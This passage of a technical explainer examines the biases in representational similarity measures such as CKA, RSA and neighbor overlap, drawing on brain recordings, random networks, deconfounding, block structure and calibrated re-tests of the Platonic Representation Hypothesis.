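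CKA is less vulnerable to this. When every network is fully observed and compared with the same brain recording, the inflated term in the denominator comes from the recording and is the same for each network. The numerator is correct on average. Recording few neurons therefore lowers all the CKA scores by about the same factor, and only random error can change their order. This doesn't hold for comparisons between brain areas, because each area has a different factor.

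Kang and colleagues applied their method to recordings from macaque V2, the visual area after V1, using 20 of the 103 available neurons and 32 image networks. The inferred similarity was consistently higher than the raw score for both CKA and SVCCA, and some networks ranked lower than others on the raw score but higher on the inferred one. The true values for V2 are unknown, so we can't tell from this test whether the inferred scores or the new order are right. For CKA, any change of order must come from the estimated overlaps, which are noisy with 20 neurons, because correcting a factor that all the networks share would leave the order the same.

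Another test, in the conference abstract, compared 168 IT neurons with the last convolutional layer of a WideResNet50, an image network, on up to 3,000 pictures. The theory predicted well how the raw scores changed with the numbers of neurons and pictures. The inferred scores depended less on these numbers but varied more between samples. With many pictures, they also rose as the number of neurons increased, so the method did not remove all the bias.

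The correction by Chun and colleagues estimates the similarity over all possible pictures and all neurons, while the one by Kang and colleagues estimates the ordinary CKA that a researcher would get from all the neurons on the pictures shown. With few pictures, this CKA is too high, and their method doesn't lower it.

### When a network's units are a sample

Both teams treat brain recordings as samples of neurons, but an artificial network usually needs no correction for missing neurons. Chun and colleagues note that a layer of N units is fully observed if the researcher has all N activations, so only the brain's side of the formula needs correcting. Kang and colleagues make the same assumption in their tests.

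A layer's units are a sample when a researcher keeps only some of them, for example to save memory, but wants to draw conclusions about the full layer. Random projections of the activations have the same effect. Units are also a sample when the researcher is studying a larger population, such as all the features a much wider version of the layer would have learned.

Correcting a complete layer as if it were a sample makes its score too high. For a layer of 512 equal-variance units with an effective dimension of 50, the unnecessary correction would add about 5% to the score. With 64 units, it would more than double the score. A layer corrected this way would score above one when compared with a perfectly aligned population.

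The same choice arises when researchers compare two networks. If they use every unit in both layers, debiased CKA is enough. If they keep 100 random units from each, debiased CKA will understate the similarity of the full layers, especially when the layers have a high effective dimension.

### Noise and distances in RSA

RSA compares two lists of distances between pictures, one from each system. It avoids the error from too few pictures because it uses only pairs of different pictures. If we randomly shuffle the pictures in one system, every pair is equally likely to get any of that system's distances, so the correlation between the two lists averages exactly zero across shuffles.

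Noise is a bigger problem. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte note in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* that noise makes ordinary distances too large and that cross-validation removes this bias. If each measurement of a neuron's response has independent noise with variance σ², the squared difference between the responses to two pictures is too large by 2σ² on average. Even two pictures that produce identical activity will seem some distance apart.

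If all distances are too large by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change on average, and neither does an RSA score that depends only on the ranking. But the excess often differs between pairs of pictures. Averaging over ten presentations of each picture reduces it to 0.2σ², while averaging over two reduces it only to σ². Pictures that the subject saw less often will therefore seem farther apart, regardless of how the brain responds to them.

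A cross-validated distance uses two independent sets of measurements. Let a₁ and b₁ be the responses of N neurons to pictures a and b in the first set, and a₂ and b₂ the responses in the second. The distance is

d²(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂) / N

An ordinary distance multiplies the noise by itself, which always gives a positive result. A cross-validated distance multiplies the noise in the first set by independent noise in the second, so the product averages zero. For a similar reason, debiased CKA drops the products of a picture with itself, and Chun and colleagues' estimator drops the products of a neuron with itself. Like debiased CKA, a cross-validated distance can be negative when the true value is near zero.

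Cross-validation requires repeated presentations of each picture, with noise that is independent between the two sets. It does not correct for neurons that were not recorded. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that squared Euclidean distances are correct on average when the researcher samples single neurons at random, just as the average height of a random sample of people is a fair estimate of their country's average. In their simulations, 50 neurons were enough for the estimated distances to correlate well with the true ones.

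Too few neurons can lower RSA scores, as they do for the closely related CKA, even when each distance is correct on average. The distances in any one sample contain random errors, which increase their spread without increasing their agreement with the other system, so the correlation falls. Chun and colleagues suggest using their estimator to correct RSA as well. Limited samples also affect estimates of shape distances, another way to measure how much two representations differ. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2024) derive worst-case bounds on how fast the standard estimators of these distances converge.

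Voxels raise another problem because each one averages the activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Averaging preserves differences in the overall level of activity but cancels much of the finer pattern. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that this stretches distances along the direction of the population's mean activity. If each voxel sampled neurons at random, subtracting each picture's average across voxels would, on average, restore the true distances up to a scale factor. The centering in CKA instead subtracts each voxel's average across pictures.

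The correlation distance, the most common choice in fMRI studies, subtracts the mean from each response pattern. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte think this is why an earlier study found such similar results in macaques and humans. The study compared responses to 92 object images in 674 macaque IT neurons and in human fMRI, and both showed the same clusters of object categories. But the correlation distance also scales every response pattern to the same variance. Two images that produce identical weak responses can then seem far apart, because most of what remains after scaling is noise. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte recommend subtracting the mean and then using Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance without the scaling.

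A real voxel averages the activity of neighboring neurons, not randomly chosen ones. In V1, neurons that prefer different edge orientations lie close together, while neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field lie farther apart. A voxel therefore loses more information about orientation than about position, and subtracting the mean does not recover the lost information.

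## Untrained networks that score as nearly identical

The errors described so far mostly disappear when researchers use enough inputs and record every neuron. But two untrained networks can still have a CKA close to one, however many inputs they use.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet by adding different random noise to every weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, far larger than most of the weights, so little of the training can have survived. The first layers of the scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After a correction called deconfounding, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

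These numbers come from 20 photographs, so chance may have contributed. Two unrelated layers with a measured effective dimension of five would score 0.26 on average with 20 inputs. But the same problem appears on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, where such layers would score only 0.0005 on average.

### How random layers inherit similarity

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so a layer will usually respond to them similarly even if its weights are random. We can calculate this effect for a layer that computes random weighted sums of its inputs.

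Let zᵢ be the i-th input, and let the layer have d units whose weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance one. The product of one unit's responses to inputs i and j averages zᵢ · zⱼ, so the corresponding entry of the layer's Gram matrix averages d(zᵢ · zⱼ). As the layer gets wider, its Gram matrix approaches a multiple of K₀, the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. A second layer with different random weights approaches a multiple of the same K₀. On a large sample, if the inputs have an effective dimension of γ,

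CKA ≈ d / (d + 1 + γ)

With γ = 10, two random layers score 0.85 at 64 units and 0.99 at 1,000 units. These are population values, so debiasing doesn't lower them.

Later layers transform the inputs more, so inherited similarity is usually strongest in the early ones.

### Regressing out the inputs

Deconfounded CKA removes the part of each layer's Gram matrix that K₀ predicts:

1. Compute K₀ from the raw inputs in the same way as K and L.
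2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K by least squares. The coefficient is α = tr(KK₀)/‖K₀‖². Do the same for L.
3. Subtract the fitted part, leaving K − αK₀ and its equivalent for L.
4. These remainders can have negative eigenvalues, which a true Gram matrix never has. Set those to zero.
5. Compute CKA between the two repaired matrices.

If all the matrices are centered and we skip the fourth step, the result is a partial correlation:

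(c_XY − c_X c_Y) / √((1 − c_X²)(1 − c_Y²))

Here c_XY is the CKA between the two layers, and c_X and c_Y are their CKAs with the inputs. If each layer has a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs, a CKA of 0.81 between the layers becomes zero after the correction, and 0.85 becomes 0.21.

Deconfounding doesn't remove the chance baseline. Its last step uses ordinary CKA, so part of the 0.43 on 20 photographs may be due to chance. With few inputs, a researcher needs to debias as well.

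### How well deconfounding works

Cui and colleagues compared the two versions of CKA in several tests:

| What the test measured | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs distinguished from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of noise levels told apart across 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with similarity between languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
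| Rank correlation with similarity between image styles | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with similarity in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

As a baseline, the team computed similarity scores for 50 pairs of untrained ResNet-18s. They then compared an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, expecting the early layers to have learned similar simple features. They counted a trained pair as distinguished if its score was above the upper 95% limit for random pairs. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks, deconfounded CKA distinguished every trained pair, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. Neither measure distinguished any trained pairs in later blocks.

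The size of the gain depends on how the random networks are made. An earlier version of the paper also reports results for random networks made by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their distribution. Against these networks, ordinary CKA distinguished 41% of the trained pairs and deconfounded CKA distinguished 51%.

For the noise test, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to copies of a trained network. A copy with less noise should be closer to the original on any set of images, and deconfounded CKA gave this result more often than ordinary CKA. Both did much better on a single set of images, where ordinary CKA scored 0.65 and deconfounded CKA scored 0.80.

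In the language test, the team fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the model to change more when the new language was further from English. Ordinary CKA tended to show the opposite, because the team computed each score on sentences in the new language, and the Russian sentences produced similar representations before and after fine-tuning. The result is good evidence for deconfounding only if fine-tuning on a more distant language does change the model more, which the test assumes.

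The improvement in predicting accuracy was too small to matter much in practice. Cui and colleagues expect the two versions of CKA to lead to similar conclusions when every comparison uses the same kind of data.

### Why shuffling the rows doesn't catch this

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two representations are independent. But if one network computes f(z) from a photograph z and another computes g(z), their outputs are almost never independent, even when f and g are random functions, because both depend on z. Rejecting independence is therefore correct, but it does not show whether the networks learned anything similar.

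Shuffling the rows destroys the inherited similarity along with any learned similarity, so the shuffled scores can't show how much of the real score came from the inputs.

Suppose two wide random layers have a CKA of 0.99 on 10,000 images, and each has an effective dimension of ten. The shuffled scores would average 0.001, so the real score would be highly significant, and more images would make it more significant. A calibrated score would stay at about 0.99, because Gröger and colleagues designed their permutation null to account for artifacts of small samples and high dimensions, and this comparison has almost none.

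To test whether training made two networks similar, a researcher has to keep the inputs matched and randomize the weights instead.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

The usual control is to run the same inputs through untrained networks with the same architectures. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100, and untrained networks. The early layers of the two trained groups were similar to each other but much less similar to those of the untrained networks.

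Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that the early layers of a trained network had a fairly high CKA with those of a randomly initialized one. Yet the two networks' filters looked completely different, and simple classifiers fitted to their activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

More recent studies show how much this baseline varies. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) uses CKA to compare encoders for satellite radar images with a fully trained one. On three data sets, CKA leveled off at 0.83 to 0.88 as training data increased, but an untrained encoder scored 0.64 to 0.70. The calculation used the unbiased estimator, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the untrained encoder's high scores. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026),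 by contrast, trained models were 30 to 100 times as similar as their untrained counterparts. Since CKA can't exceed one, the untrained models must have scored about 0.03 or less.

The radar paper attributes its high baseline to the encoder's convolutions, which produce spatially correlated features even without training. Similarity inherited from the images could also explain it. An untrained network can't separate these explanations because its features depend on both the architecture and the inputs. Comparing the trained encoder with the raw pixels would help separate them.

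*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses random noise, pixels, and untrained versions of 79 architectures as baselines. The untrained networks shared features with one another far more than chance would predict, but these features were very different from the ones that trained networks share. Comparing untrained networks with each other therefore shows how much similarity arises without training, but not how much of a trained representation was there from the start. Measuring that requires comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

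Subtracting the untrained baseline from the trained score doesn't measure how much similarity is due to learning. Training can replace the similarity networks had before training with learned similarity, so two networks could score 0.7 both before and after training for different reasons.

### Blocks of similar layers

A high score can also come from a small minority of the inputs, so it doesn't by itself show that two layers are redundant. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that when networks are large relative to their training set, many consecutive layers have a CKA close to one with each other. On a chart comparing every layer with every other, these layers form a bright square, which the paper calls block structure.

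In these layers, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, so CKA mostly compares the two layers' leading patterns of activity across the inputs. The layers in a block share their leading pattern, but this pattern differs between networks trained from different starting weights.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the pattern to a few images. Most images had small values along the leading direction, but these had values orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Solid blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

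When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They used the minibatch estimator with unbiased terms, so debiasing does not prevent block structure. Collecting more images wouldn't help either, because about the same share would have blue backgrounds.

A few extreme images can produce a high score. Suppose two layers are unrelated except that the same 1% of images are outliers in both. In each layer, these images all lie in one direction from the center, ten times as far out as a typical image, and contribute about half of the variance. If the remaining variance has an effective dimension of 20, the layers have a CKA of about 0.95.

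The blocks don't seem necessary for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues penalized networks during training whenever the leading direction held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without making the networks less accurate.

A few directions also dominate the activations of some language models, as in the final layer of GPT-2 small. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models like this, one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions were needed to account for the same share. As a simple check, *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, recomputes CKA without the 1% of features that have the largest average activations. In the five models it studies, the largest feature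 is 32 to 83 times the median.

### Moving points without changing the function

Davari and colleagues proved that a group of inputs can also make CKA misleadingly low. Take a centered table X and make a copy in which some of the points move a distance c in one direction. Let s be the share of points that stay put and m their mean. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

(s / (1 − s)) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √PR

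where PR is the effective dimension of X. The reason is that almost all the variance in the copy eventually comes from the difference between points that moved and points that didn't. CKA then measures only how much of the variance in X follows the same division. If half the points move, ‖m‖² is 5% of the average squared length, and PR is 20, the limit is 0.22.

This movement need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also prove that two groups separated by a flat boundary can move apart without changing the boundary or its margins, while CKA still falls to the limit in the formula.

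They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the last layer before the output. Moving one class away from the others brought CKA close to zero, even though a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving a single image could also make CKA very low, but only if it moved far. If PR is 20, one point among 10,000 would have to move about 50 times the length of a typical activation to lower CKA to 0.67.

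The team then trained networks to produce chosen CKA values while keeping their outputs close to the original's. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the CKA between all the network's layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved far from everything else, as the theory suggests. They also removed most of the block structure from wide ResNet-34s, which changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

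Networks aren't ordinarily trained to produce particular CKA values, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these transformations may never occur in many applications. But dominant images arise without anyone trying to produce them, so any important score is worth recomputing without the most extreme inputs.

### Is inherited similarity real?

One could reply that none of this similarity is spurious, because two networks that place the same photographs close together share a structure, wherever it came from. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, connect this reply to holism, the philosophical view that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same pattern of distances represent the inputs alike by definition.

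The reply is correct for claims about the geometry itself. Two random layers with a CKA of 0.99 do arrange those images in nearly the same way. If a neuroscientist wants to know whether a brain area preserves the similarities between images, removing those similarities would discard what the study is meant to measure. Cui and colleagues agree that deconfounding is unsuitable for some work in neuroscience. Deconfounding can also remove something that both networks learned, if they learned to preserve similarities in the input, so a low deconfounded score doesn't prove that two networks differ.

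However, the reply doesn't support the claim that training made two networks converge, since the same score can appear before training. It also doesn't support the claim that they use the same features. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another on images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. They chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the normal network. When the test images contained the pixel, RSA between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. Without the pixel, the second network could barely classify anything. An interpretability researcher who worked out how the normal network recognizes a dog would learn nothing about how the other one does.

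Regressing out raw-pixel similarity would probably not expose this case, because one pixel barely changes the overall similarity between two photographs. A researcher who suspected the pixel could remove it and test again, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that in natural images the misleading feature is usually unknown and may be present throughout the data set.

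## Vision and language models that seem to converge as they grow

A vision model and a language model can't process the same input, but researchers can give one a photograph and the other its caption, and use the two representations as matching rows in the matrices they compare. Pixels and words have little in common, so the inputs themselves create much less similarity between these models than between two image networks. If the two sets of representations still have a similar structure, a likely reason is that both models have learned something about what the photographs show.

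Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used comparisons of representations to argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging toward one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They give three reasons why larger and more general models should converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

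They also prove convergence for an idealized case. Some models learn by judging which observations tend to occur together. In an ideal learner of this kind, the dot product between two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one description, these probabilities would be the same for images and descriptions, and the two learners would have the same dot products. Centering removes the constant, so their CKA would be one. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues expect this to limit how far real models converge. When they varied caption length, longer captions gave higher similarity.

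### The evidence from 1,024 captioned images

The main experiment used 1,024 images and captions from WIT, a data set drawn from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the procedure was:

1. Run the images through the vision model and the captions through the language model.
2. At each layer of the vision model, take the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image. At each layer of the language model, average the activations over all the tokens in the caption.
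3. Cut off activations above the 95th percentile, since a few huge values can dominate a layer, and scale every row to length one.
4. Compute neighbor overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and report the layer maximum.

Huh and colleagues took the maximum because nobody knows in advance which layers of the two models should correspond. They borrowed the idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings.

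The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models were transformers trained in several ways. The number of neighbors a language model shared with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted web text. Better vision models also shared more neighbors with the language models. But the highest score was only 0.16, and the paper leaves open whether this is strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity.

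CKA played little part in this evidence. Huh and colleagues tried it first and found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They considered it too strict for their purpose, since it depends on how similar a model's representations of unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also tried computing CKA over near neighbors only, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbors.

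In the theory, the idealized learners agree on every dot product, but a high neighbor overlap requires agreement only about which inputs are closest. Shi and colleagues make the same point about distances.

### Two ways for larger models to score higher by chance

Larger models are usually both wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues argue that each of these can raise a similarity score without any convergence.

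Width matters because the number of inputs stays at 1,024 as the layers get wider, and the chance baseline of ordinary CKA rises with effective dimension. A test on real networks compared the last layers of vision models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The score a pair needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Width doesn't set the baseline directly, but effective dimension seems to grow with it in these families.

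Depth matters because of the search over layers. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above the average one. Suppose that each pair's chance score has mean μ, and that its upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then for M pairs,

E[maximum] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ + t is at most M times the bound for a single score, or M · exp(−t²/2σ²). This product drops below one at t = σ√(2 log M) and then falls so quickly that higher values add little to the average. The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent. Neighboring layers are usually similar, so the real inflation is smaller than it would be for M independent scores.

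How much the search raises the score depends on σ. With independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about one standard deviation above the mean for four pairs and about four for 16,384 pairs. For two layers of noise with 1,024 features and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of CKA is 0.0007. Searching 16,384 such pairs would raise the score from 0.50 to about 0.503, so nearly all of the inflation would come from width. In real models, the baseline also varies from layer to layer, and the search can favor the layers where it is highest.

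Neighbor overlap has a much lower baseline, k/(n − 1), which is the same for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues prove that this baseline is exact under shuffling for any distribution of activations, as long as ties between distances are broken at random.

For unrelated models, the baseline score with k = 10 and n = 1,024 is 0.0098, and the number of shared neighbors per input follows a hypergeometric distribution. If the inputs contributed independently, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the highest score among 768 pairs of layers would be only about 0.013 by chance. Huh and colleagues' top score of 0.16 is far above that. It means the two models share an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbors, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models.

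### The calibrated score

To remove both kinds of inflation, Gröger and colleagues apply the whole procedure, including the search over layers, to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
2. Put the second model's inputs in a random order, and use that same order for all of its layers.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum again. This is one chance value.
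4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K chance values.
5. Sort T and the K chance values together from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the significance level, usually 0.05.
6. Rescale T so that the threshold becomes zero and perfect similarity stays at one:

calibrated score = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

For measures whose highest possible value isn't one, that value replaces the 1 in the denominator. The p-value is

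p = (1 + number of chance values at or above T) / (K + 1)

Suppose, for example, that two models have a layer maximum of 0.60 and that the highest of 19 chance values is 0.52. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 values (the 19 chance values and the observed maximum), which is 0.52. The calibrated score is then 0.08/0.48 = 0.17, and p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one chance value had been above 0.60, the threshold would have been 0.60, the calibrated score would have been zero, and p would have been 0.10.

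If a larger pair of models has a layer maximum of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.82, its calibrated score is 0.03/0.18, which is also 0.17. The larger models look much more alike by raw score, but the calibrated score is the same for both pairs.

Using the same shuffled order for all the layers preserves the relationships among them. If each layer had its own shuffle, the chance scores would vary more independently than they do in the real comparison, and their maximum would tend to be too high. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work either, because with 768 pairs and a 5% level, about 38 pairs of unrelated layers would pass their own thresholds, and the maximum would almost always be above zero.

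The p-value is valid if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every pairing of rows is as likely as the real one. The real maximum is then equally likely to take any position among the K + 1 sorted values, so it lands in the top 5% no more than 5% of the time. As with CCA, if the inputs come in groups, the shuffles must preserve those groups.

*The Platonic Brain* (2026) adapts the method to models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Successive stretches of a recording resemble each other, so shuffling them freely would destroy structure unrelated to the pairing. The study instead shifts one model's inputs by a fixed number of places, wrapping around at the end, and applies the same shift to every layer. A recording cut into n stretches allows only n − 1 such shifts, few enough to try them all.

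### Checks on simulated data

Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features, using 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level. As the ratio of features to inputs rose, raw CKA drifted upward while the calibrated scores stayed at zero, both for normally distributed entries and for entries with heavier tails. The calibration wrongly reported similarity no more than 5% of the time. When a shared signal was added to the matrices, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

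To test how searching over layers affects similarity scores, the team built pairs of models from independent noise, with 2 to 128 layers each and eight times as many features as inputs. The maximum raw CKA across pairs of layers rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when the team calibrated each pair before taking the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this trend.

Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA in simulations, both with and without a real signal. But shuffling also works for measures that have no debiased version. It takes little computation, since for CKA and neighbor overlap a shuffle only relabels similarities already calculated. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, and Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

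In another test, the team fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Calibration still doesn't remove similarity inherited from the inputs. Random linear layers have a population CKA near zero only if the inputs' effective dimension is much higher than the number of units in each layer, and natural images don't usually meet that condition.

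### What changed for the 204 pairs

The reanalysis followed Huh and colleagues' procedure on the same kinds of models. It covered 204 pairs of vision and language models, with between 0.19 and 8 features per input. For each measure, Gröger and colleagues calculated the size trend as the correlation between the layer maximum and the language model's rank in predicting text:

| Measure | Size trend before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
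|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, DINOv2 pairs only | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 pairs only | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The DINOv2 rows cover only 48 pairs because each shuffle takes much longer with Procrustes distance. The team converted Procrustes distances to similarities, so a positive trend means that models become more alike.

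Measures that use the similarities between all pairs of inputs lost about half or more of their trend. Neighbor overlap kept nearly all of its trend, and two other measures restricted to near neighbors also kept theirs. The results were much the same at significance levels of 1% and 10%, and when a continuous measure of how well each model predicts text replaced the ranking.

Subtracting the threshold from neighbor overlap scores can't change their correlation much, because the threshold is the same for every pair of models apart from small differences due to the search. A score of 0.16 would become about 0.15.

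Huh and colleagues described the trend in CKA as very weak, although its raw correlation is 0.86. A correlation measures how consistently the scores rise, not how steeply, so a small, steady rise can have a high correlation. The reanalysis removed most of this trend, which Huh and colleagues hadn't relied on, and confirmed the trend they had used.

Calibrated CKA stayed above zero. Similarity was significant at the 5% level for all 204 pairs under both CKA and neighbor overlap, and most pairs had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Every language model therefore shares some structure with every vision model by either measure. The open question is whether the shared structure grows with the models.

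Gröger and colleagues say that calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model size, but a correlation of 0.45 does not support so strong a claim. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so they are far from independent. Across 12 independent models, a correlation of 0.45 would have a p-value of about 0.14, which neither establishes a trend nor rules one out. A correlation of 0.84 would have a p-value below 0.001.

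The result for debiased CKA is the hardest to explain. Its baseline is zero at any width, so width inflation can't have produced its raw trend of 0.65. The search over layers can't have contributed much, since debiased CKA between unrelated layers has a standard deviation of only 0.0014 on 1,024 inputs. The threshold should be a few hundredths at most, so subtracting it should have left the trend almost unchanged, yet the trend disappeared. For ordinary CKA, Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a layer maximum can itself remove a trend.

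### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge toward shared local neighborhoods but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about how things relate to one another. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighborhoods, but the reverse isn't true, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is the weaker claim.

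They caution that similarity has no known true scale, so a calibrated score can provide evidence of convergence but can't prove it, and the lack of a trend doesn't rule it out. They also note that their statistical guarantees depend on the inputs being exchangeable.

Under the hypothesis, models also agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues base this claim on CKA with an RBF kernel, whose bandwidth sets how near two inputs must be to count as similar. At a bandwidth of 0.1, raw scores were near one, but calibrated scores were about zero and most pairs of models weren't significantly similar.

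This is weak evidence that the distances differ. For rows of length one, an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 gives two inputs half a unit apart a similarity of about 0.000004. Nearly every input is similar only to itself, so the chance baseline is close to one and the test would have trouble detecting agreement about distances even if it existed. At larger bandwidths, the similarity between the models was significant again.

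You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested the same claim more directly. They started from neighbor overlap and gave each shared neighbor a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its distance:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

Here D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and t sets the tolerance. As the tolerance dropped from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the calibrated scores fell and the trend with model size flattened. This supports the claim that distances converge less than neighborhoods do. But at a tolerance of 0.01, a 1% difference in distance cuts the weight to 0.37 and a 10% difference cuts it to almost zero, so two models with fairly similar distances could still score low.

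You and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues about whether convergence is only local. Unlike neighbor overlap, CKA both covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two properties, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees. Each tree connects all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links, but the comparison counts only which links two models share. With the same calibration of the layer maximum, this overlap also increased with model size. They found a similar pattern for video and text.

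However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models are of this kind, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the measurement of neighbor overlap with k = 1. The models also share more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the study did not establish a trend with model size among them. The trees are therefore only slight evidence of convergence beyond local neighborhoods.

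### Video and newer language models

*Dynamic Reflections* (2025) extended the comparison from photographs to video and found that the similarity between video and text depends heavily on how rich both are. Gröger and colleagues followed its approach with 1,024 captioned videos and four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the language model's capability. Neighbor overlap rose clearly with capability for the two larger video models but not for the two smaller ones, which suggests that a weak video model limits how similar its representations can be to those of even a strong language model.

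The language models in the original study are now old. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) tested 21 models, including newer ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It measured each model's neighbor overlap with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated that overlap with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was only 0.46 on the original WIT images. On DOCCI, whose captions are long and detailed, it was 0.66 both before and after calibration.

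Length alone doesn't explain the difference. When Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. They think the correlation depends on how clean and visually informative the captions are. On another data set, with short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26 and not significant.

The trend also depends on how one measures capability. On DOCCI, overlap correlated with accuracy on the science questions in ARC (0.73), but not significantly with scores on the mathematical word problems in GSM8K, though Huh and colleagues had found that models closer to a vision model did better on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning draws less on the knowledge that images and text share.

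Their comparisons also help interpret Huh and colleagues' top score of 0.16. On WIT, the highest overlap between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, at layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. Two vision models reached 0.538 on the same images, and two language models reached about 0.5 on the captions. By this measure, a vision model and a language model are about a quarter as similar as two models of the same kind.

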